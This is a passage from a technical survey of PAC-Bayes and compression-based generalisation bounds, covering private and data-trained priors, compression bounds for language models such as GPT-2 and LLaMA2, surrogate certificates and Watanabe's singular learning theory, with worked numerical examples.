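kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two privacy terms add 0.006 to the right side at ε = 0.1 and 0.51 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the bound is therefore at least 0.40 even with zero training error and zero KL divergence.

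If the loss lies between 0 and 1, one draw from a Gibbs posterior is ε-differentially private with ε = 2β/n. With n = 60,000, an ε of 0.1 allows β = 3,000. At β = n, ε is 2 and the error bound is at least 0.86. A private prior can therefore be trained on all the examples only at a fairly high temperature (small β).

Langevin training satisfies the privacy condition only in the limit, where it reaches the Gibbs posterior. Dziugaite and Roy proved that a prior mean close to a private one is good enough if the bound includes an extra KL term, but they could not measure how close their networks came. With a prior trained at β = 1,000 on MNIST, they obtained a bound of 0.21 for a classifier with 12 per cent test error and 0.65 for one with 6 per cent. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got much better results for the same architecture by splitting the data.

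Dziugaite and Roy also tested an earlier bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, whose prior is a Gibbs distribution with the population risk in the exponent. This prior is valid because it depends on the data distribution, not the sample. Nobody can compute it, but the KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior to it has an upper limit that depends only on β, n and δ. The bound therefore becomes vacuous, like the second-law bound, at the temperatures where networks can memorise random labels. For the same two classifiers, it gave 0.26 and 1.

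### A test set usually gives a better certificate

The network at the centre of a trained prior is trained without the second part of the data, so we could stop after step 2 and use that part as a test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two options for 14 published certificates, and the test-set bound was smaller than the certificate in 13 cases. The exception was a dataset on electricity prices, where the certificate was 0.223 and the test-set bound was 0.229.

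The table shows six of these cases. The test-set bound is a Chernoff bound with the same confidence as the certificate, 0.965. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed 30,000 and 18,000 remaining examples for CIFAR-10, but a dataset of 50,000 leaves 25,000 and 15,000. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table use the correct counts, which raise the test-set bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points.

| Data, network | Data used for the prior | Test error, prior centre | Test error, posterior | Certificate | Test-set bound |
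|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 0.217 | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.226 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.157 |

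These test-set bounds are estimates, because Picard-Weibel and colleagues used each network's error on the official test images in place of its unpublished error on the second part of the training data. The two error rates should be close, and most of the differences in the table are large enough that they would remain despite a small discrepancy.

Dziugaite and colleagues answer that the posterior learns from all the data, while the network in a test-set bound doesn't. In the table, however, the posterior and the prior's centre have almost the same error. Some other runs learned more from the second part of the data. With the 9-layer network and half the data for the prior, another training objective reduced the error from 0.252 to 0.231, but the certificate rose to 0.373. A test set is nearly always the better choice for someone who only wants a guarantee, as it was in the small problems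 that Foong and colleagues studied.

### How much prior mass a guarantee needs

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also make a more general argument that applies to every kind of prior. It starts from their result, mentioned in the section on Gibbs posteriors, that the best guarantee a prior allows depends only on how training error is distributed under it. The result covers any bound that depends on the posterior only through its mean training error and a divergence such as the KL, and increases with both. This includes all three standard forms, but not some other PAC-Bayes bounds, such as those that also use the variance of the losses.

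Replacing any posterior's density relative to the prior with its average over all predictors with the same training error leaves the mean training error unchanged. By Jensen's inequality, it also can't increase the divergence, so the bound can't get worse. Two architectures with the same distribution of training errors therefore have the same best bound, whatever their size or structure.

Moving prior mass to predictors with lower training error can only improve the best bound, so a good guarantee requires a minimum prior mass on good predictors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated this minimum for the linear bound. To guarantee 1.5 per cent error with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of at least about 5×10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below about 1.7 per cent.

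They argue that this condition is demanding, though it may look easy to satisfy. Suppose a prior already sorts the MNIST images into 20 pure clusters, two for each digit, and labels each cluster uniformly at random. The probability that all 20 labels are right is 10⁻²⁰, far below the threshold. Labeling each image independently at random would make the probability far smaller still.

### The threshold depends on the inequality

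The figure of 5×10⁻¹² is specific to the linear bound. As in the earlier worked example, let the posterior be the prior restricted to the zero-error predictors, which have prior probability m. The binary-kl bound is then at most 0.015 if

ln(1/m) ≤ 60,000 × (−ln 0.985) − ln(2√60,000/0.035) = 906.8 − 9.5 ≈ 897

A prior mass of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ is therefore enough. In the cluster example, the prior could start with 389 clusters and label them all at random. The linear bound, even with the best β, requires a mass of 5×10⁻¹¹ on zero-error predictors, which allows only ten clusters.

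The two inequalities differ so much because the target error is small. To certify an error of G with zero training error, the linear bound allows a KL of about 2G²n, while the binary-kl bound allows about Gn, which is about 33 times larger at G = 0.015. The KL is the negative logarithm of the required prior mass, so this factor multiplies the exponent of that mass.

The allowance shrinks quickly if the good predictors make some training errors. The next table assumes that they all have the same training error and that the rest of the prior is useless.

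| Training error of the good predictors | Mass needed, linear bound | Mass needed, binary-kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻³⁹⁰ |
| 0.5% | 2×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹⁵ |
| 1% | impossible | 10⁻²¹ |

Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would weaken the requirements, and that deep learning applications use tighter bounds. Their theorem also holds for the binary-kl bound, but we can't conclude from their numerical threshold that ordinary priors are inadequate for that bound.

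We don't know whether a random-initialisation prior meets the weaker requirement. The best certificate with such a prior in the first table is 0.217. Its posterior has a KL of about 6,200 nats and still misclassifies 5 per cent of the training images, which is far from 897 nats at zero error. But this is the KL of a Gaussian posterior found by imperfect optimisation, so we can't infer from it how much prior mass the good predictors have.

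Picard-Weibel and colleagues give another reason for pessimism about random weights. In very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the output becomes almost independent of the input as the number of layers goes to infinity, so a prior over such networks can hardly favour good classifiers. But this result is for infinite depth, and the MNIST networks discussed here have three or four layers.

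### What a good prior explains

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". This is largely right for priors trained on part of the data. The certificate of 0.028 on MNIST is small mainly because training the prior on 30,000 images produced a network with 2 per cent error on other images. The bound doesn't explain why that training succeeded. If it had failed, the bound would still be valid but larger.

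Dziugaite and colleagues consider such bounds more informative than a test-set bound, because the KL measures how predictable the final weights are from the first part of the data. A test-set bound does not measure this stability, which is a property of the training algorithm. But stability alone does not imply a low error, since an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same bad network is perfectly stable. The low error still has to come from the prior or from what the posterior learns afterwards.

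By contrast, the success of a prior fixed before seeing any data is evidence about the architecture and the data. With uniformly random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes, the average prior mass of the zero-error predictors is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ for any architecture, by the same reasoning as for coin-flip labels. If the mass for the true labels were 10⁻³⁹⁰, the architecture would suit this task far better than an arbitrary task. The bound would then prove that this is enough for good generalisation, without appeal to the details of SGD, because a predictor drawn at random from those that fit the data would have an error below 1.5 per cent.

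*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) likewise attributes the tightest bounds to date to the free choice of prior. These bounds use priors that favour compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that such priors must put enough mass on good predictors, but they credit the idea of compression, rather than PAC-Bayes, for the tightness of the bounds.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the question of why a trained network generalises with the question of why a prior favours good predictors. This is progress if the prior is simple and independent of the data, because the answer then depends only on the architecture and the task. If the prior was trained on 30,000 images, we still have to explain why that training worked, which is nearly the original question.

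## Priors that favour compressible networks, up to large language models

A prior can also favour networks with a short description. Such a prior needs no training examples and gives useful bounds for networks far larger than the MNIST classifiers in the previous sections, including language models with billions of weights.

### Code length as a prior

Suppose we agree, before seeing the data, on a code that turns strings of bits into networks, and that no complete description is the beginning of another. If we produce bits by flipping a fair coin, we get a particular k-bit description with probability 2⁻ᵏ. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. A network with a k-bit description then has a prior mass of at least 2⁻ᵏ, and more if other descriptions lead to the same network. For a posterior that puts all its mass on this network,

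KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) ≤ k ln 2

Each bit therefore adds at most 0.69 nats. Because the posterior is a single network, the bound applies to that network without noise on its weights. The proof needs only the weighted union bound from the first section.

For example, suppose a network classifies 50,000 training images without error, and that we can rebuild it from 1,000 numbers of 4 bits each. The description has 4,000 bits, or 2,773 nats. Ordinary files don't mark their own end, and doing so adds about 2 ln k, or 17 nats. With δ = 0.05, the right side of the binary-kl inequality is

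B = (2,773 + 17 + 3) / 50,000 = 0.056

and the bound on the error rate is 1 − e^{−B}, or 5.4 per cent. (A union bound over single networks doesn't need the ln(2√n) term.) If the network misclassified 5 per cent of the training images, the bound would be 15.6 per cent.

This calculation does not depend on the number of weights. The network could have ten million, provided the decoder can compute them all from the 1,000 numbers. Storing ten million weights at 32 bits each would instead give a KL of 222 million nats and a vacuous bound.

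With ten balanced classes and zero training error, the bound reaches 0.9, the error rate of guessing, when the description is about 166,000 bits long, which is enough to list the 50,000 labels.

The most general code of this kind uses computer programs in a fixed language. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given network is the network's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, but any file from which we can rebuild the network gives an upper limit, which we can use in the bound instead.

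### Training networks to be short

Zhou and co-authors applied this idea to ImageNet in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019), using methods that remove weights or store them less precisely. In 2022, Lotfi and co-authors obtained tighter bounds on image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by restricting training to a small random subspace of the weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure, which has these steps:

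1. Use a random seed to generate the initial weights θ₀ and a matrix P with one row per weight and only d columns.
2. Set the weights to θ₀ + Pw and train only the d numbers in w.
3. Round each number in w to one of a few levels, and continue training the numbers and the levels together.
4. Store the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which uses about log₂(1/f) bits for a level that occurs with frequency f.
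5. Add the bits needed to specify the levels and any settings chosen by trial, such as d. A choice among N settings listed in advance takes log₂ N bits.

The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from the seed, so only w needs to be in the file. With d = 25,000 and 11 levels, w takes at most 86,500 bits. If half the entries of w share one level and the rest are spread evenly over the other ten, arithmetic coding reduces this to about 66,500 bits.

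A larger d usually lowers the training error but lengthens the file. The learner can try several values and keep the one with the smallest bound, since step 5 already accounts for the choice.

### Bounds for whole documents

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In December 2023, Lotfi and colleagues released the first non-vacuous bounds for such models trained from scratch.

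The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they treated each document as one example and its average loss per token as the loss. This loss is the cross-entropy, which has no maximum, so they mixed the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

p_h = (1 − α)p_θ + α/V

The loss on a token is then at most log₂(V/α) bits. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, this maximum is 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The learner can choose α after training, which adds a few bits to the description.

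Computing the training loss on the full dataset, OpenWebText, would have taken three days on eight GPUs. Lotfi and colleagues instead used a random sample of 10,000 documents, which took 45 minutes on one GPU. They account for the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which adds about 0.23 bits to the bound when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

To shorten the file, they combined the random subspace with LoRA, a method that writes the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. The results for the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 are below, with losses in bits per token.

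| Training method | Bound on loss | Validation loss | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace and LoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 0.964 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 1 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 0.965 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 1 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 0.9999 |

The bound for the best compressed model is only 1.6 bits above the model's validation loss, so most of the bound comes from the model's poor predictions. A loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, and 4.35 bits to choosing among about 20. The compressed model often generates ungrammatical text.

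Still, the bounds depend on the order of tokens in the text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, all the bounds became worse, and the bound on next-token error became vacuous.

They also concluded that larger models are more compressible and generalise better. The evidence for this is weak. As the models grew from 124 million to 849 million weights, the bounds on the loss were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits, and the bounds on next-token error showed no trend. But they tried fewer settings for the larger models, so better bounds for those models probably exist.

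The code can also include a network trained on other data. The pretrained weights then add nothing to the description because the decoder already has them, as with a prior centred at pretrained weights. For QQP, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, compressed fine-tuning of GPT-2 gave an error bound of 35 per cent. Starting from random weights gave a bound of 72 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

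### Bounds for individual tokens

OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens but far fewer documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens as the sample size, so the network's description can be much longer before the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

The proof handles the dependence between tokens as follows. Fix a model before seeing the text. At each position, subtract the actual loss on the next token from its expected loss given the preceding text. This difference can depend on everything that came before, but its average, given the preceding text, is zero. The running sum of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality gives it the same kind of bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives a sum of independent variables. A union bound weighted by the prior then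 extends the result to every model. With m tokens and a loss range of Δ, the penalty is

Δ√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

This bound applies to the average loss we would see if we kept every context in the training text and drew a new next token for each, which is not quite the population risk. It therefore does not directly cover contexts outside the training text. If a context allows only one continuation, the new token is the same as the original, so a model that has memorised the original predicts the new one perfectly.

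Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts have several plausible continuations, especially at the start of a sentence. Using the language model LLaMA2-7B, they found high entropy in the continuations at many positions. They also sampled new tokens from it and estimated the bounded quantity for several sizes of GPT-2. The estimates had a 97.9 per cent correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This suggests that the quantity is informative, but the bound still isn't a guarantee about new documents. The quantity suits antibody design better, because biologists often start from known sequences and propose changes at particular positions. For antibody models, the best bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

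With 9 billion tokens, compressing much less severely worked best. Lotfi and colleagues rounded the 124 million weights of the public GPT-2 model and obtained a bound of 7.61 bits. The rounded model still writes good text. The subspace method gave about 10.5 bits with the same type of bound.

For comparison, a Markov chain that predicts each token from the previous one had a bound of 10.5 bits. The bound rose to 15.3 bits for a chain that uses two previous tokens and 22.4 bits for one that uses four, because their tables of statistics are longer. The transformer's bound fell as its context grew, which shows that the model learned more than which words tend to follow each other.

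The largest models in the study came from the LLaMA2 family. LLaMA2-7B has about 7 billion weights, and at 2 bits each they take 14 billion bits, or 9.7 billion nats. The dataset, Amber, has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the penalty on next-token error is about

√( 9.7 billion / 2.4 trillion ) = 0.064

With 9 billion tokens, the same file would add 0.73. The table gives this estimated penalty for three models, alongside the published bounds.

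| Model, 2 bits per weight | Estimated penalty | Bound on next-token error | Bound on loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.064 | 0.475 | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.087 | 0.479 | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.201 | 0.583 | 6.39 |
| Uniform guessing | – | 0.9999 | 14.97 |

Subtracting the penalties suggests training errors of about 41, 39 and 38 per cent, so the larger models fit better, but not by enough to offset the larger penalties for their longer files. We don't know what text Meta used to train these models. The bounds are valid whatever it was, but text that had no influence on a model could serve as a test set, with no need for the penalty.

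### Why the gap might shrink with scale

People usually train larger models on more data. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a token-level bound for models trained at this ratio.

They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits per parameter after rounding. The description then has a length per token, in nats, of about

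C = (N/D) · b ln 2

The expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original model by at most the sum of four terms. Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with V = 50,000, b = 3 and N/D = 1/20, which makes C roughly 1/9.

| Source | Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | C ln V | 1.2 |
| Variation of the loss | Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.5 |
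| Rounding | increase in training loss | 0.1 |

Here Σ measures how far the loss on each token is from its expected value under the model's predicted probabilities. The total is about 1.8 nats, compared with a training loss of about 2 nats and a loss of 11 nats for random guessing. Azuma's inequality would add at least 2.6 nats instead of the 1.2 nats that C ln V adds.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters with public training data. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model, which they could not round successfully. The variation of the loss and the increase in loss from rounding both fell as the models grew. The terms C ln V and √(2C) stayed the same, because the ratio of parameters to tokens and the number of bits per weight were fixed. These two terms make up most of the bound on the generalization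 gap, so at 4 bits that bound improves only slightly with scale.

The prediction of a much smaller gap comes from a different estimate of description length. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it. They repeat this until the receiver has all the text and, as a by-product, the same trained model. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting what it would cost to send the text with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

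Σₖ [ loss on token k during training − loss on token k after training ]

This information is the area between the training curve and its final height. A similar area formula gives the KL divergence of a Gibbs posterior. If the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data D falls like D^{−β}, the information grows like D^{1−β}, and the information per token falls like D^{−β}. With a published estimate of β = 0.37, the information grows like D^{0.63}. For Pythia, the information grew roughly like the square root of the number of parameters.

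For the Pythia models, this estimate gives worse bounds than 4-bit rounding, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to become the smaller of the two at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. It is not a strict upper limit on description length, because a better code might use the final model to send the text in fewer bits, and the subtraction would then remove too much. Finzi and colleagues add that they infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape.

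A more recent method uses self-generated training data to produce shorter codes. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the bound on OpenWebText fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token as models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, with the data fixed at 2 billion tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter instead, the certified gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats. In the same experiments, bounds based on rounding ordinary networks became much looser as models grew. These results support the prediction that larger models can have shorter descriptions relative to their data, though 247 million parameters is small by current standards.

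A short message can describe a predictor without listing its weights. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same argument to AI research agents, which can overfit a validation set by testing many ideas on it. One agent experiments freely and then writes a short message, which a second agent must use to rebuild the predictor without access to the validation data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a message of at most 20 tokens contributes at most 227 nats to the KL term, regardless of how many experiments the first agent ran. Using a language model's probabilities as the prior over messages would lower this contribution for messages that are natural to write.

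### Does the bound cover the network people use?

A compression bound applies to the compressed network, not to the original. A model rounded to a few bits per weight may differ little from the original, but the document-level bounds cover a model with more than twice the loss of ordinary GPT-2. Three recent papers propose guarantees for the original network.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a simpler network h and then measure how often it disagrees with the target network f. If f is wrong on an input, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

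R(f) ≤ R(h) + probability that f and h disagree

Estimating the disagreement requires no labels, only independent inputs from the same distribution, none of which either network used in training. A test-set bound then limits the true disagreement. If h was trained on those inputs, the bound needs a further correction for the description length of h. For cross-entropy, the method in practice also requires labelled examples.

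The target networks had test errors of 0.5 per cent on MNIST and 5.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. The certificates depended on how Bazinet and colleagues obtained the surrogate.

| Surrogate | MNIST certificate | CIFAR-10 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes, Gaussian noise | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The smallest certificates come from applying an ordinary test-set bound to a surrogate. The compressed surrogates also rely heavily on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues first trained them on 20 per cent of the MNIST images or 50 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and the file then described only a small adjustment to the pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 the file was about 30 bytes, and the adjustment improved the network only marginally, if at all.

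A poor surrogate limits how tight the certificate can be, even with unlimited data. Two networks' disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates, so the certificate can't be lower than 2R(h) − R(f) if the surrogate h has a higher error than f. For the compressed surrogate on CIFAR-10, which had a test error of 15 per cent, this limit is about 24 per cent.

The method is most useful when labels are expensive. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. Using those images' labels, an ordinary test-set bound on the target network's error would be about 6.5 per cent. The same inequality can also bound how much rounding changes a network's predictions. For two text classifiers based on DistilBERT and GPT-2, the bound on disagreement between the original and the best 4-bit version was about 2 per cent.

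*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also uses a stand-in, built from a limited number of concepts. Specifying which P of the m available concepts the stand-in uses takes at most P ln(em/P) nats. The bound adds the measured difference in loss between the language model and the stand-in.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, bound the error of the trained network itself, not a surrogate. They divide the inputs into 200 regions and add to the training error a penalty that depends on how many training examples fall into each region. They assume independent examples, a bounded loss, and regions chosen without reference to the network or its training set. The network may depend on the training set in any way. They report bounds below 56 per cent for 30 ImageNet classifiers with up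 to 645 million parameters. For a large vision transformer with a test error of 20 per cent, the best bound was 30 per cent.

However, this theorem can't be correct as stated. With regions placed at random in the space of images, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because it depends only on the images and a few constants, so it would be the same if the labels were random. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95.2 per cent of random ImageNet labels. Its training error of 4.8 per cent gives a bound of about 41 per cent, but its true error on new random labels is 99.9 per cent.

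One step of the proof fixes the trained network and then wrongly treats the training examples as independent draws. That is valid only for a network chosen without using those examples, in which case Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.1 percentage points.

Of these proposals, the surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues soundly answers the objection, but it needs held-out data and its best results depend on a test set.

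### Does explaining generalisation require universal induction?

Compression bounds take the code as given. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) ask what could justify choosing one code over another. They start from the "no free lunch" theorems, which compare learners across all possible problems. Suppose an unknown function maps 19 inputs to 19 possible outputs, and we have seen its value at three inputs. At any fourth input, each possible output occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of the functions that match those three values. A learner that treats all functions alike therefore can't do better than guessing.

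Past experience can't solve this by itself, because learning which problems to expect is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every successful learner starts with a preference that does not come from data.

Their proposed preference is Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs, weighting a program of k bits by about 2⁻ᵏ. Its total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of a given k-bit program by at most k ln 2, the same term as in a compression bound. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it is an ideal rather than a practical method.

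A familiar objection is that description length depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the programs access to all the information the learner already has, which they call its vantage point. *Hamlet* then has a very short description for anyone with a copy. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this form of Solomonoff induction only if its code contains extra information about the data. No small program can create such information, so in their view no realistic predictor can do much better.

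The decoder in a compression bound can also use earlier information, such as GPT-2's pretrained weights. But the decoder, like any prior and unlike the vantage point, can't depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite PAC-Bayes and compression bounds among "positive indications" that theories of why models don't overfit may apply to practical networks. They object that a soft preference for some predictors prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. This agrees with PAC-Bayes, where an unsuitable prior gives a large KL divergence and a useless bound. But once someone has found a short description that fits the data, the guarantee holds without any justification for the code, so in this sense certifying that a particular network generalises does not require universal induction.

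The bound doesn't explain why a short description of the labels exists. Of all the ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, at most one in 2¹⁶²⁰⁰⁰ can be described perfectly in 4,000 bits or less. Universal induction doesn't explain why real labels would be among these rare cases either. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't ensure accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative would be much better. They also leave open whether neural networks favour short programs in general. They cite a proof of a closely related but different claim, that random weights in wide networks disproportionately produce functions that much narrower networks can also compute.

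## Why the KL can stay small when there are many parameters

A compression bound requires finding a short description of the network, but the KL can also be small without one if many settings of the weights work about equally well. If these good settings have total prior probability p, a posterior that spreads over all of them in proportion to the prior has a KL of ln(1/p), however many weights the network has.

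### From prior volume to −ln Z

Let Δ(w) be the excess risk of weights w, meaning their population risk minus the lowest risk that any weights achieve. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights with an excess risk of at most ε, which we can think of as their volume. Define

Z₀(β) = E_{w∼P}[ exp(−βΔ(w)) ]

Z₀(β) is the partition function Z with the excess risk in place of the training error. Catoni's result on the area under the temperature curve implies that −ln Z is on average at most −ln Z₀(β) plus β times the lowest achievable risk, so Z₀(β) is a useful guide to Z.

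If we keep only the weights with Δ(w) ≤ ε, we get Z₀(β) ≥ V(ε)e^{−βε}, so

−ln Z₀(β) ≤ βε + ln(1/V(ε))

With ε = 1/β, the right side is 1 + ln(1/V(1/β)). If one network in 10¹⁰⁰ has excess risk below 1/β, then −ln Z₀ is at most about 231 nats, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. The number of weights affects the bound only by changing how quickly V(ε) shrinks as ε falls.

### When every direction matters

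Suppose a single setting w* is best, and the excess risk rises quadratically in every direction around it. With axes along the principal directions,

Δ(w) = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where every curvature hᵢ is positive. Statisticians call such a model regular. The weights with an excess risk of at most ε fill an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/hᵢ). Halving ε divides each of the d axes by √2, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^{d/2}.

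For large β, only weights near w* contribute to Z₀. The Laplace approximation treats the prior density as constant there, which leaves a Gaussian integral:

−ln Z₀(β) ≈ (d/2) ln β + ½ Σᵢ ln hᵢ − ln P(w*) − (d/2) ln 2π

At β = n, the first term is (d/2) ln n. Wang and Yang point out that this is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing statistical models. With 50,000 examples, the term is 5.4 nats per parameter.

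The approximation can be very poor for a large network, because it assumes that β is large enough for the data to pin down every direction. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at w* with standard deviation σ, we can compute the integral exactly:

−ln Z₀(β) = ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + βσ²hᵢ)

A direction adds almost nothing to the total if βσ²hᵢ is much smaller than 1. Suppose a network has a million weights, with σ = 1 and β = 50,000. If every curvature is 1, the total is 5.4 million nats. If 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have a curvature of 10⁻⁸, the total is about 5,660 nats, of which the 999,000 flat directions contribute only about 250. In the second case, (d/2) ln β would begin to approximate the total only when β was well above 10⁸.

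This is why flat minima can help a PAC-Bayes bound. The curvature matters relative to the prior's spread, because rescaling a network can change its curvature without changing the function it computes. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* derives a related bound for models that fit their training data almost perfectly. In that bound, the test error depends on the curvature of the loss, the noise in the data, which solutions the training method tends to find, and the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights.

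### When directions are redundant

In a neural network, many curvatures can be exactly zero, because different weights compute the same function. The best weights then form curves or surfaces, which may cross each other. Models of this kind are called singular, and the Laplace approximation fails for them. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of singular models in which, for small ε,

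V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^{k−1}

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number k is its multiplicity. To get from the volume to the partition function, we write Z₀(β) = β∫e^{−βε}V(ε)dε. With k = 1, this integral is cΓ(λ+1)β^{−λ}. In general, at β = n,

−ln Z₀(n) = λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded as n grows

A regular model has λ = d/2 and k = 1. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2.

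Two parameters are enough to see the difference. Let the prior be uniform on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. If the excess risk is a² + b², the region with Δ ≤ ε is a disc of area πε, and the square has area 4. If the excess risk is a²b², the region is a cross around the two axes, where |ab| ≤ √ε. Its share of the square is

√ε + ∫_{√ε}^{1} (√ε/a) da = √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The table also includes a², where b has no effect at all.

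| Excess risk | V(ε) | ln(1/V), ε = 10⁻² | ln(1/V), ε = 10⁻⁴ | ln(1/V), ε = 10⁻⁶ | λ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | πε/4 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | √ε | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1/2 | 2 |

A general method for harder cases is to change coordinates until the excess risk near the minimum is a product of powers u₁^{2k₁}u₂^{2k₂}…, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also multiplies the volume element by powers u₁^{h₁}u₂^{h₂}…. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The function a²b² is already a product, and both coordinates give 1/2. For a² + b², we can substitute a = u and b = uv, which gives u²(1 + v²) and a volume factor of |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

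The cross appears in the two-weight linear network f(x) = abx. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the excess squared loss is a²b², which is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. If the correct output is x instead, the excess loss is (ab − 1)². The best weights then form smooth curves, so λ is still 1/2 but the multiplicity drops from 2 to 1. The multiplicity therefore depends on the function to be learned as well as on the architecture.

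### A bound for finite samples

Watanabe's formula describes what happens as n goes to infinity with the model fixed. Wang and Yang turn it into a PAC-Bayes bound for a finite n. Their main assumption is a version of the Bernstein assumption from the section on Gibbs posteriors. It requires that, for some constant L, every w and every s in a range around zero,

E[ exp( s(ℓ_w − ℓ_{w*} − Δ(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( s²LΔ(w)/2 )

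where ℓ_w is the loss of w on a random example.

The proof uses the PAC-Bayes argument twice. One application bounds the posterior's population risk by a training quantity, and the other bounds that training quantity by a population quantity. What remains is an integral like Z₀, which does not depend on the training set. With β = n/L, which minimises the factor in front of the bracket, the Gibbs posterior G satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

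E_{w∼G}[Δ(w)] ≤ (4L/n) · [ λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C ]

where C does not depend on n. The bound falls roughly like 1/n, and d does not appear in the leading term.

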